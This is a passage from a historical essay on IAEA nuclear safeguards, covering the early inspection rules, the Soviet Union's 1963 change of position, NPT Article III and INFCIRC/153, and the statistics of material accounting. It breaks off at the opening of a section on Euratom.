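
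The trial was also easier than a real inspection would have been. The ten inspectors watched one batch of fuel in a country that wanted them to succeed. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons and no reason to steal plutonium from Yankee. The trial tested the inspectors' methods well, but it could not show how they would fare against an operator trying to deceive them.

The IAEA counted 36 reactors in 11 states under its safeguards in 1964, and 82 plants in 32 states in 1970. The 82 plants were 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and 4 plants that made or reprocessed fuel. Inspectors were doing less than these totals suggest, because the agency included reactors still under construction and agreements not yet in force. The safeguards budget rose from $354,000 in 1965 to $1.27 million in 1970, or about $15,500 per plant. The agency did not hold a training course for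 inspectors until 1969, seven years after the first inspection.

### What the rules left uncovered

INFCIRC/26 and INFCIRC/66 both used item-specific safeguards, which covered a named plant or shipment and whatever came from it. INFCIRC/66 did not limit where inspectors could go inside a covered plant, but they had no right to visit the country's other reactors and could not say how much nuclear material the country had altogether.

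Even the covered material could be hard to track. At West Valley, the agreement put the plutonium in the Yankee fuel under safeguards, but covered the uranium only as far as inspectors needed to check it to account for the plutonium. Sharpe called this restriction "unnatural and artificial". If a country sent safeguarded fuel to one of its own reprocessing plants that was not under safeguards, it could agree with the agency to keep inspectors in the fuel store until the fuel moved into the plant. The inspectors left the plant once the last safeguarded material was gone.

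Mixing fuel created a larger gap. Under INFCIRC/66, if less than 30 per cent of the fissile material in the fuel of a country's own reactor was under safeguards, the agency safeguarded only the same share of the plutonium the reactor made. At 30 per cent or more, it safeguarded all the plutonium. Suppose a quarter of the fissile material came from a supplier that required safeguards, and the reactor made 40 kg of plutonium a year. The agency would safeguard 10 kg, and the country could use the other 30 kg without restriction. The rule was fair to countries that had mined most of their own uranium, but it let a supplier's fuel help run a reactor whose plutonium was mostly uninspected.

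Safeguards could also end. INFCIRC/66 called it "desirable" for agreements to keep covering the plutonium a country produced, but did not require it, and it allowed safeguards to lapse when an agreement expired. A country could also withdraw material from safeguards by substituting an equal amount of the same element, of similar or better quality. This made sense only if the country had other material that the agency was not inspecting, which the rules treated as normal.

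Much trade never came under the rules. In 1962 and 1963 South Africa and Israel told the agency that South Africa had delivered ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel. Israel promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, and nobody put it under safeguards. Ten tonnes of oxide contain about eight and a half tonnes of uranium, so even if the agency had supplied it, Israel could have claimed the same exemption as Japan, provided it declared little other natural uranium. Israel was then building a large natural-uranium reactor at Dimona, which the agency has never inspected.

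INFCIRC/66 could cover a whole country if its government asked, and Fischer mentions one government that did. Most governments accepted safeguards only where a supplier insisted on them. India's Tarapur power station, built with American help, was on the agency's list in 1970. Bhabha had fought to keep natural uranium free of inspection for the sake of another Indian reactor, the CIRUS research reactor. CIRUS was not under the agency's safeguards, and the inspectors had no right to ask what India was doing with its plutonium.

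## Why did the Soviet Union turn from opposing inspections to backing them?

From 1956, the Soviet Union sided with India in its fight against inspections, and a Soviet delegate was still attacking the agency's safeguards in September 1962. Nine months later, the same delegate voted to extend them to the largest reactors and told the Board that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task.

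### The years of opposition

Moscow had at first been more open to inspections, accepting in principle in 1955 that the agency should have inspectors as long as they respected national sovereignty. But it joined the agency to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and to keep the United States from dominating peaceful nuclear work around the world. Opposing inspections won it some of that influence by pleasing India, Egypt and other developing countries, and had few drawbacks.

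The Soviet government also had an older fear of the intrusive controls in the Baruch Plan. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on nuclear questions from the late 1940s and later helped negotiate the NPT, said that Moscow had not asked its own customers to accept inspectors because it was "kind of afraid" of those controls (Hooper and Rissanen, 2007, *Transcript of Interview with Roland Timerbaev*).

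On the Board, the Soviet Union supported India's attempt in June 1958 to delay creating a safeguards division. It also opposed inviting Euratom to send an observer to that year's General Conference, arguing that nothing could "cancel the military character of EURATOM", but lost the vote 15 to 3. In January 1961 it opposed the first safeguards rules, INFCIRC/26, although Soviet and Czechoslovak experts had helped draft them, according to a State Department paper.

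Molotov, who had warned Dulles in 1954 that power reactors would spread bomb material, became the Soviet ambassador to the agency in 1960. He held that post when his government opposed the first rules for inspecting reactors. According to *History of the IAEA*, he had asked for a post in Europe after three years as ambassador to Outer Mongolia. The Dutch refused to have him, so Moscow sent him to Vienna, because an ambassador to the agency did not need the host's consent.

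Vassily Emelyanov, the Soviet member of the Board, argued against safeguards at the General Conference on 19 September 1962. The IAEA's *Official Record of the Sixty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1962) summarises his speech. He said that the Statute had meant control to be secondary to promotion, and that the West was using the agency's peaceful work as a front, which he compared to a shop that hangs out a ram's head and sells dog meat. He called the safeguards system premature and "a monstrous bureaucratic arrangement". He complained that in three years the agency had helped to arrange the supply of material or equipment only six times, and that the Board had already released three of the countries concerned from safeguards. Norwegian physicists who wanted to rearrange the fuel in their NORA reactor had to wait for the Board to meet and approve the change. He thought it senseless for inspectors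 to practise on four American reactors at the agency's expense.

Some of this was fair, since the Board itself had admitted in an IAEA memorandum that July that a year and a half of experience was too little for the general review it had promised. But the inspectors had so little to do partly because suppliers, including the Soviet Union, bypassed the agency. In the same speech, Emelyanov boasted that his government had helped build ten reactors abroad under its own agreements.

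Emelyanov may have been more open-minded in private. A State Department document describes a conversation he had with Western scientists, which the American physicist Isidor Rabi was to report to John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission from 1958 to 1961. They discussed whether control was needed only at plants that separate plutonium or enrich uranium. Emelyanov agreed that technical talks on the subject might be useful, but stressed that he was speaking only for himself. The first safeguards rules covered neither kind of plant, so someone could think those rules useless and still want some form of control.

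### The vote of June 1963

The change probably began before June 1963. In February nobody on the Board voted against extending the rules to large reactors, so by then the Soviet Union had at least stopped voting no. In June it voted for the extension and joined the call for a general review of the system. Emelyanov then made his statement about safeguards and said the governors already knew this was the Soviet view, though Fischer describes the audience as startled.

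When the General Conference met in September, Emelyanov was much friendlier, as the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1963) shows. He praised the treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed in August to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He also welcomed a May 1963 agreement for American and Soviet atomic scientists to visit one another. He no longer attacked safeguards, but he still called promoting peaceful uses the agency's "main function", which is hard to reconcile with what he had told the Board in June. The General Conference, unlike the Board, met in public, so he may have been trying not to offend countries that Moscow had encouraged to oppose inspections.

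Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, refused to follow the new Soviet line, although Soviet scientists were working at its nuclear centre in Cairo. Its delegate said that extending safeguards to large reactors would create "a fictitious feeling of security" without limiting the nuclear powers, and asked the conference to wait. The conference endorsed the extension anyway, by 57 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions. Three years earlier, 19 countries had voted against the original rules.

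The Soviet Union still objected to other parts of the agency's work. Emelyanov complained about its laboratories and its research contracts, including one on irradiating chrysanthemums. He also said that the Soviet Union would not "pay one cent" towards technical assistance if members made contributions compulsory. An explanation therefore has to show why the Soviet position on inspections changed between September 1962 and June 1963, but not its position on these other matters.

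### The thaw after Cuba

The timing of the Soviet change closely fits the Cuban missile crisis, which came in October 1962, a month after Emelyanov's attack and four months before the Board's vote without dissent. Goldschmidt, who sat on the Board for France, thought the main cause was the improvement in US-Soviet relations that followed the crisis and led to the test ban treaty. Timerbaev also told Khlopkov (2017, *Roland Timerbaev*) that the crisis had changed how leaders in both capitals thought about the urgency of nuclear arms control.

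The treaty cannot have caused the change, because the Soviet Union switched its vote two months before signing it. More likely, both came from a wish to reduce the danger of war. But that wish does not explain why Moscow cooperated on safeguards while it was still quarrelling over the budget. The agency was a minor part of Soviet-American relations, which Moscow could have improved without giving up a policy that pleased its friends in Asia and Africa.

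One reason may be that Moscow had less to gain by objecting after India, the leading critic, let the extension of safeguards to large reactors pass in February 1963. Supporting safeguards also placed little burden on the Soviet Union, because the rules gave inspectors no right to enter Soviet plants. Moscow continued to refuse inspections even at its peaceful plants during the NPT talks, as George Bunn, an American negotiator, recalled in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006).

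### Regret over China

The Soviet Union had also learned from its experience with China that helping an ally develop nuclear weapons could be dangerous. Khrushchev wrote that his government had given China "almost everything they asked for", trained its scientists, and had a prototype bomb packed for shipment before cancelling at the last moment. Fischer, who quotes this, warns that Khrushchev was not always a reliable witness, but suggests that Moscow must have bitterly regretted its help once China became hostile and seemed likely to aim some of its weapons at the Soviet Union.

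Moscow's experience with China would have been a good reason to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons, but it came too early to explain when the Soviet position on inspections changed. Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese bomb programme and withdrawn its specialists by the end of 1960, yet it went on opposing safeguards for at least two more years. In his 1962 speech Emelyanov even listed China among the countries where Soviet-built atomic centres were "successfully operating". Although he could hardly have admitted regret in public, he did not have to mention China at all.

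The Soviet experience with China was also a poor argument for inspections. The Soviet Union had helped China with the bomb itself, so it needed to stop helping. Inspectors at declared reactors would not have prevented that help, and Bunn asks how they could ever have verified that the Soviet Union had not given China bomb designs or material. The experience may well have made Soviet officials more cautious about exports and more willing to sign a treaty against giving other countries the bomb, but its link to the June 1963 vote is weaker.

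### Fear of a German bomb

Fischer has "no doubt" that the underlying cause was West Germany's growing nuclear industry. Timerbaev told Hooper and Rissanen that several factors had combined but that Germany mattered most, less than twenty years after the war. He also said that historians disagreed over whether the thaw, Germany or Japan had counted most.

The Soviet fear of a West German bomb was real, but it was much older than the change in policy. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) quotes a Soviet statement of July 1956 which warned that Euratom would allow a "revanchist" West Germany to make its own atomic weapons. The Foreign Ministry repeated the warning in March 1957. In those same years, Moscow was calling inspections a violation of sovereignty, so fear of Germany alone doesn't explain why it later supported the agency's inspectors.

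Timerbaev attributes the change to a growing danger that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make them on its own territory, but the promise didn't cover making them elsewhere. In 1957, he recalled, its defence minister signed a secret agreement with his French and Italian counterparts to build an enrichment plant in France and to make weapons there. De Gaulle cancelled the agreement the following year, but Moscow had found out about it. By 1963 the West Germans were planning enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as power stations. The United States was also promoting the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO allies, including West Germany, to share control of a nuclear-armed fleet.

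Agency inspectors could have done something about the plants, but in June 1963 they had no prospect of entering them. The 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom had left West Germany's inspections to Euratom, and Fischer concedes that nobody could be certain this would change. Moscow may have been preparing for a time when Agency inspections there became possible. The 1961 rules did not cover large reactors, reprocessing plants or fuel factories, so they would have been of little use in an advanced nuclear country. Moscow also could not easily demand that West Germany accept a system the Soviet delegate had called monstrous. It therefore made sense for Moscow to help improve the system before demanding it for West Germany.

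Moscow's delay in making the demand weakens this explanation. Its first draft of the NPT, on 24 September 1965, contained no safeguards. Four days later the Board gave final approval to INFCIRC/66, with Soviet support. According to Timerbaev, the Soviet Union left safeguards out of the draft to avoid overloading the talks, because its first aim was to block the Multilateral Force by forbidding nuclear powers to give weapons to groups of countries as well as to single ones. This is plausible, since a share in an American fleet would have brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons than a reactor would. But it also means that in 1965 Moscow did not yet consider inspecting West Germany urgent enough to include in the draft.

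The clearest evidence for the German motive dates from September 1966, when Igor Morokhov, who led the Soviet delegation to the agency, told Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was his government's main concern. According to Timerbaev, who cites Seaborg's diary, Morokhov also said that preventing the spread of weapons would take stricter safeguards than the agency then applied. The German explanation is therefore strongest for the years after 1965. The missile crisis better explains the timing of the 1963 change of vote, while concern about West Germany probably explains why the new policy lasted.

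### Disagreement inside the Soviet government

The change was perhaps less sudden in Moscow than it looked in Vienna. Timerbaev told Hooper and Rissanen that Soviet ministries had disagreed about safeguards since the Board began to write its rules. The atomic ministry wanted to stop work on detailed procedures, arguing that the Statute's article on safeguards was enough. The Foreign Ministry was more sympathetic. Gromyko, the foreign minister, refused to withdraw, so Soviet delegates kept taking part, though without much enthusiasm.

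This would explain why a Soviet expert helped to draft rules that his government then opposed. It would also explain how Moscow could change its vote so fast, since one ministry already favoured the new policy and only had to win the argument. However, Timerbaev worked for the Foreign Ministry, and his account makes his own side look good. It also doesn't explain what decided the argument in 1963.

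### What Soviet support changed

The agency gained a great deal from Soviet support, whatever the motive. In February 1965 the Board provisionally approved the safeguards rules in INFCIRC/66 by 22 votes to none, with 2 abstentions. The General Conference endorsed them unanimously that September, and the Board later extended them unanimously to reprocessing plants and fuel factories. The Soviet Union also joined the United States, West Germany, Japan and others in paying for research on better safeguards methods.

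Governments still disagreed about safeguards, but largely no longer along Cold War lines. Moscow became, in Timerbaev's words, "more Catholic than the Pope" about inspections. He remembered the Americans supporting Soviet proposals on the Board that West Germany and Japan disliked. On these questions the two superpowers, which did not have to accept inspectors, sided against industrial countries that might have to. The Soviet Union was now helping to write the kind of rules that India, with Soviet backing, had called unfair in 1956.

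Poland and Czechoslovakia took the new policy further at the 1966 General Conference by offering to put all their nuclear activities under the agency's safeguards if West Germany did the same. Until then, Fischer notes, Eastern Europe had shut out all international inspectors. That same month, Morokhov told Seaborg that if the Americans could persuade West Germany to accept the agency's safeguards, the Soviet Union would have to arrange for Eastern Europe to accept them too.

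The offer would help Moscow whether or not the West Germans accepted it. If they refused, Poland and Czechoslovakia would not have to accept inspections, and the West Germans would look as if they had something to hide. If they accepted, Moscow would get inspectors into the country it feared most, in exchange for inspections of allies whose nuclear programmes it already supplied and largely controlled. The offer is therefore weak evidence that Poland or Czechoslovakia wanted inspectors for their own sake. But it proposed checking everything in a country's nuclear programme, which the agency had almost never been asked to do. Norway went further at the same conference and proposed that every country without nuclear weapons should accept such checks.

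Moscow soon asked for the same thing in the treaty talks. It had said in March 1966 it was willing to consider using the agency's safeguards to verify the NPT. On 17 November its negotiators proposed that every party without nuclear weapons accept the agency's control over all its peaceful nuclear activities. The American counter-proposal that autumn also called for safeguards on all peaceful activities, but did not require the IAEA to apply them.

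## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty require, and how did INFCIRC/153 put it into practice?

The American and Soviet proposals of autumn 1966 still differed over who should inspect the Euratom countries. In its first draft of the NPT, in August 1965, the United States had asked governments to cooperate with "IAEA or equivalent international safeguards", where "equivalent" meant Euratom's safeguards. The Soviet Union saw this as letting West Germany and its allies inspect themselves.

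### The blank article

The two governments had not settled the matter when they put matching drafts of the treaty before the Geneva disarmament conference on 24 August 1967. The drafts left Article III, the safeguards article, blank (Ozga, 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*).

A compromise came quickly. On 1 September, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet negotiator, Roshchin, offered a new draft of the article. His American counterpart, William Foster, doubted that it would satisfy Washington or its allies, but he thought it departed considerably from the earlier Soviet position and said he would recommend trying it out on the allies. Later that month the European Commission (1967) told Euratom's member governments that the American and Soviet positions were gradually converging. In October the American ambassador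 Robert Schaetzel accepted the Soviet draft in a note to the Commission, *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel* (1967), because he believed it would let the Euratom countries negotiate with the IAEA as a group.

West Germany had a strong bargaining position in these talks because the treaty would be worth little to Moscow unless West Germany joined. In 1967 it tried to remove the safeguards article or, failing that, to keep inspections to a minimum. Its scientists at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre had worked out a method in which inspectors would follow the flow of nuclear material past a few "strategic points" in each plant, using instruments where they could, instead of walking through the whole plant. The Soviet negotiators at first rejected this approach. According to Ozga, they accepted it when the West Germans convinced them that West Germany would not join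 the treaty without it. The negotiators wrote the principle into the treaty's preamble before anyone had proved that it worked.

Countries without nuclear weapons also repeated India's 1956 complaint that the nuclear powers were writing rules for everyone else. Some proposed inspecting the nuclear powers' civilian plants too. The United States and Britain promised to open theirs, except those connected with national security, but the Soviet Union refused. American and Soviet negotiators filled in Article III in their joint draft of 18 January 1968, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

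### Article III clause by clause

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. In Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear explosives. Article III deals with checking that promise.

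Paragraph 1 of Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the IAEA. These safeguards apply to all source and fissile material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, regardless of who supplied the material or whether the state mined it at home. The clause that Thailand had proposed for the Statute in 1956 allowed the IAEA to agree to this work.

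The promise in Article II is wider than the checks in Article III. A country could break Article II by building the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, but inspectors would check only nuclear material. Mason Willrich, an American legal scholar whom Ozga quotes, pointed out in 1968 that full verification would require access to every place suspected of weapons work. He thought this would probably have made the treaty unacceptable to many governments, including some with nuclear weapons.

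Paragraph 2 covers exports and binds every member, including the nuclear powers. None may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissile material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under safeguards. For many years suppliers took this to cover only the material they sold and whatever their equipment produced. A country that stayed out of the treaty could therefore keep buying reactors under item-specific safeguards without opening the rest of its programme to inspection, as non-nuclear-weapon members had to do.

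Paragraph 3 protects industry by requiring that safeguards not hamper a country's economic or technological development or its nuclear trade. Safeguards must also respect the preamble's principle about strategic points and Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty does not forbid members from enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, as long as they declare the work and accept inspections.

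Paragraph 4 lets countries sign their agreements individually or in groups, which was the concession to Euratom. It also sets two deadlines. Countries that joined at the start had to begin negotiating within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and those that joined later had to begin by the day they joined. Each agreement had to be in force within 18 months of the start of negotiations. The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, so the original members had until 1 September 1970 to start negotiating and, if they started that day, until 1 March 1972 to bring their agreements into force. Article III sets no penalty for missing these deadlines.

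### The Safeguards Committee

The IAEA could have met these deadlines with its existing rules, INFCIRC/66. In 1968 it had used them for an agreement covering all nuclear activities in Mexico. The Tlatelolco Treaty, a 1967 pact to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, required Mexico to have such an agreement. But once the leading industrial countries realised that they would be inspected too, they thought INFCIRC/66 too flexible. Fischer recalled in the IAEA Bulletin that they complained it left too much to the discretion of the agency's staff and allowed too many inspections.

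On 11 March 1970 the Director General sent members a draft agreement adapted from INFCIRC/66, which his staff had tried out in talks with Finland. Thirty-one governments replied, and many wanted something new. In April the Board set up a Safeguards Committee open to every member of the agency, and 48 took part. *Nuclear Safeguards*, a chapter of Fischer's official history, describes the committee's work. The committee first met on 12 June 1970 under Kurt Waldheim, later the UN Secretary-General. Waldheim soon left for another post, and Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist, replaced him. Some NATO governments had worried about putting a scientist from a communist country in such a sensitive position, but Fischer thought Straub did an outstanding job.

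The United States and the Soviet Union, which did not have to accept inspections themselves, wanted inspectors to have wide access, as did Canada and most of Eastern Europe. Japan and the five Euratom countries without nuclear weapons wanted access to be narrow. They had large nuclear industries and feared that inspectors would pass their trade secrets to competitors, especially those in the nuclear powers, whose own plants were exempt. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) explains that the other side had to take their concerns into account because these countries had not yet ratified the treaty, which would have had little value without them.

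The most important argument was over whether the IAEA would measure anything for itself. Everyone agreed that each government should keep accounts of its nuclear material. Japan proposed that the agency should check only that the government was running its control system, without verifying the system's findings. The Americans and Soviets insisted on "independent measurements and observations", and they won. In return, the agency had to make full use of the national accounts and consider their quality when it decided how much to inspect.

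The Euratom countries did better on access. In routine inspections, inspectors would go only to strategic points agreed in advance. Safeguards would apply only to nuclear material, whereas under INFCIRC/66 they could also apply to plants and equipment. But the Euratom countries accepted wider access for inspections at the start of an agreement and for those held when routine inspection was not enough. Japan tried to abolish unannounced visits but failed.

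Uranium exporters wanted to keep inspectors away from their mines and mills. The Americans and the IAEA staff proposed starting safeguards at uranium concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore, but South Africa refused outright. Under the compromise, inspection starts only when the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, but governments must report exports and imports of the less refined material.

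The committee also discussed whether the IAEA should use any information it could get about where a country kept nuclear material. Australia's delegate objected that when relations between two countries worsened, one might feed the agency false reports that the other was stockpiling weapons material, and the agency would end up doing police work. This was a real danger, but the agency could have treated such reports with suspicion and still kept the right to investigate them. The majority preferred to rely mainly on what governments declared.

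Australia also objected to a draft that said the purpose of safeguards was to "prevent" diversion, since only a government could do that. The objection had merit, since, as *IAEA and International Safeguards*, a study from the US Office of Technology Assessment, later observed, the agency has no police powers. The final text makes verification the purpose. Inspectors might deter a government from diverting material by making it likely to be caught, but they could not stop it.

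The treaty's timetable put the committee under pressure. Some members had to begin negotiating their agreements by September 1970, only a few months after the committee started work. The committee left many details to later talks between the agency and each government. It finished on 10 March 1971, and the Board approved the result, INFCIRC/153, in April. By the end of June, 29 countries were negotiating agreements based on it.

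### What governments and inspectors had to do

INFCIRC/153, printed as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), is a model agreement in 116 paragraphs. The first part sets out rights and duties, and the second procedures. Each country also agrees "subsidiary arrangements" with the agency, which specify the details for each plant, including its strategic points.

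A government first sets up a national system to measure and record its nuclear material. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement comes into force, it sends the IAEA an initial report of all this material. The agency uses the report to create a single inventory for the whole country, so inspectors are no longer limited to tracking one supplier's uranium.

The government also describes the design of each plant. The agency uses this description to divide the plant into "material balance areas", each small and well defined enough for someone to measure everything that enters and leaves and to count what is inside. The government reports changes in each area within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen, so the agency might not record a transfer made on the first of the month until two months later.

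The agency can then carry out three kinds of inspection:

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors can go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the initial report and later changes, and material entering or leaving the country | Before strategic points are settled, any place where the initial report or related inspections indicate nuclear material; for transfers, the place the government has named | A week, or 24 hours for transfers |
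| Routine | To check reports against records, measure material and look into discrepancies | Strategic points and the plant's records | 24 hours at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent; a week at most others; none for some visits chosen at random |
| Special | To follow up a possible loss, or to fill the gap when the government's information is inadequate | Additional places, with the government's agreement | As soon as possible after consulting the government |

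A strategic point might be the tank where a reprocessing plant measures dissolved fuel, or a door that a camera can watch. By definition, the points together must give inspectors all the information they need under normal conditions. If the agency chose them well, inspectors would lose little by being limited to them at a plant that worked as the government had described. They would have more trouble if someone had altered the plant, because the change might be in a part they did not visit. Jiri Beranek, a longtime Czech member of an IAEA advisory group on safeguards, told Ozga that strategic points also made inspections more expensive and complicated.

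INFCIRC/153 also limits the amount of routine inspection. For reactors, the agency may spend up to 50 inspector-days a year for each one in the country. Under INFCIRC/66, inspectors could have visited most large power stations at any time. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the limit is 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year or 450, whichever is higher, where *E* is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput in effective kilograms. A reprocessing plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could receive about 2,700 inspector-days, enough to keep two inspectors there around the clock. Because of the square root, the limit for a plant four times as large would be only twice as high.

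If a government refuses a special inspection, it can take the disagreement to the Board or to arbitration. But when the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the government to act at once. The Board can also report a country to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This is one of the strongest provisions in INFCIRC/153 because the agency does not have to prove that anyone took the material. The Board can act if a government has obstructed inspectors so much that they can't tell what happened.

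### Fuel for submarines

Under the Statute, a country must not use the agency's help for "any military purpose", but the NPT forbids only nuclear explosives, so a member may build a nuclear-powered submarine. Governments considering nuclear ships did not want foreign inspectors on board, and paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets them remove the fuel from safeguards.

The government must first tell the agency about the activity, promise not to use the material in explosives, and confirm that it has not promised a supplier to use the material only peacefully. The government and the agency then agree on how long to suspend safeguards. The government tells the agency the amount and composition of the material, but the agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn its secrets. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

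This is a serious gap, because some naval reactors burn uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and inspectors could not check whether the fuel was in the submarine. The Director General narrowed the gap somewhat when he argued to the committee that enrichment and reprocessing are not military activities in themselves, so the plants that make or reprocess submarine fuel have to stay under safeguards. A government could withdraw the fuel from safeguards, but it could not cite its navy as a reason to close its whole nuclear industry to inspectors.

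### Material accounting

INFCIRC/153 makes accounting the main method of verification, with seals and cameras to support it. For each material balance area, the operator works out how much material should be there and compares this with a physical count:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a large reprocessing plant dissolves 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which 1 per cent, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. Its accounts for the year might look like this:

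| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 300 |
| Plus receipts | 8,000 |
| Minus shipments | 7,900 |
| Stock that should be there | 400 |
| Minus closing stock, as measured | 372 |
| Material unaccounted for | 28 |

The missing 28 kg may have been taken to make bombs, or it may only reflect measurement errors. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in a spent fuel element directly, so the operator has to dissolve the fuel, measure the volume of the liquid and analyse a sample. Each step introduces an error. Some plutonium also sticks to the pipes or goes out with the waste. The calculated loss can even be negative, which would mean that the plant seemed to have gained plutonium.

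The stated aim of INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", but it does not define a significant quantity. An expert group that the Director General set up in 1975 helped supply the numbers. A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, including material lost in making it. The IAEA settled on 8 kg for plutonium, so the 28 kg missing from the plant would be three and a half significant quantities.

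If the measurements have a standard error of 1 per cent of the plutonium passing through, that error is 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody took anything, the material unaccounted for in a year would differ from zero by more than 80 kg about one time in three. Inspectors could therefore learn almost nothing from a result of 28 kg, and the theft of 8 kg would move the result by only a tenth of the standard error.

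Suppose inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year without theft. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the inspectors must set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. A theft would have a 95 per cent chance of setting it off only if it reached twice that level, about 263 kg, which is enough for about 33 bombs. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence would require a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the plant's throughput.

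More frequent counting makes theft easier to detect. If the plant balanced its books every month, about 667 kg would pass through between counts, and a 1 per cent error would be less than 7 kg. Inspectors could then reliably detect a sudden theft of about 22 kg. But a thief who took a little each month could still hide a larger total, particularly if the errors did not cancel out, as with a scale that always read slightly low. Counting may require stopping the plant and flushing out its pipes, which an operator would not want to do every month.

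Most reactors are much easier, because inspectors can count the fuel elements, check their serial numbers and seal the reactor between refuellings. Since most of the world's declared plants were reactors, accounting worked well for most of what the IAEA had to inspect. At the large reprocessing plants, the IAEA had to supplement accounting heavily with cameras, seals and inspectors who stayed on site.

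### What the accounts could not show

Inspectors could not use accounting to find a plant that the government had left out of its report. Suppose a country mines its own uranium, purifies it in one secret plant and enriches it in another. It has broken its agreement, because it should have declared the uranium once it was pure enough for enrichment. But no inspector visits the mine, and the uranium never enters a declared plant, so the accounts of every declared plant could balance while the country built a bomb.

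The drafters knew about this danger. Fischer recalled that in the 1960s he and his colleagues at the agency had speculated informally about secret plants. They thought that national intelligence services would have to find them, and that the agency would then send a special inspection. Ozga reports that American officials likewise told a member of the agency's staff that the IAEA need not search, because the United States would tell it when necessary. This left the agency dependent on governments that might not know, or might have reasons to keep quiet. A special inspection also required the inspected country to agree or the Board to demand it, and the agency hardly ever used them.

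Fischer complained that INFCIRC/153 encouraged what he called "mufomania", an obsession with material unaccounted for, or MUF. For years experts argued over whether the IAEA could safeguard a large reprocessing plant in West Germany or Japan. Fischer thought a government that wanted a bomb was much more likely to build a secret plant than to take "teaspoonfuls of plutonium" from a plant full of inspectors. The experts' problem was real, as the arithmetic above shows. But Fischer was probably right that a careful government would choose the secret plant, because inspectors already at a declared plant might catch it diverting material.

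### Did the agency already have the power to look?

In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting. Governments then argued over whether INFCIRC/153 had given the agency too little power or the agency had failed to use the power it had.

The wording of INFCIRC/153 gives good support to the view that the agency had more power than it used. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. The word "declared" does not appear there, and a government could not reasonably reduce the obligation by hiding some of its material. The agency can also make special inspections when a government's information is inadequate, including at places outside the usual list. Fischer wrote in 1997 that it was "not correct" to say that the document limited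 inspections to declared material. Its drafters had expected that a large unexplained loss might point to a secret plant.

Those who read the document more narrowly can reply that the same paragraph applies safeguards only "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and that nearly all the detailed terms concern material a government has reported. Some drafters thought of it this way. Italy's delegate told the committee that he could not imagine the agency concerning itself with material that a country had not placed on the inventory. Fischer himself, in the article published in 2007, wrote that under the bargain with West Germany and Japan, safeguards would apply only to material in declared plants.

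The negotiating record might have helped settle the matter, but much of it was hard to get. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that the American government had a detailed review of the record by 1984. Doubts about safeguards after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had prompted the review. The American government kept it confidential until 1996, by which time governments had spent several years debating how to strengthen the system.

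They were then negotiating the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* reports that the main limitations were thought to lie in the safeguards system itself, though the agency also needed to apply it better. Lawyers still disagree about how much authority INFCIRC/153 gives the agency. Laura Rockwood, formerly a senior lawyer at the IAEA, has defended a broad reading. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a blog post replying to her, argues that the debates over the protocol support a narrower one, because governments were so unsure whether the agency needed new legal authority.

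That is weaker evidence than it looks, since governments may write a power down more clearly without having lacked it before. The broad reading better describes the agency's duty, which was to verify all the material, declared or not. But that duty was of limited use when inspectors could routinely visit only agreed points in declared plants. To go further, the agency needed some reason to suspect a particular place, and INFCIRC/153 gave it few ways of finding such a reason.

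## How did Euratom keep its own inspectors and still accept the IAEA's?

The Safeguards Committee had written INFCIRC/153 for a country that kept its own nuclear accounts and let the IAEA check them. Euratom's members had handed their accounting to a common institution in 1958, and they did not want to take it back so that the IAEA could inspect them one by one.

### What Euratom's inspectors could do

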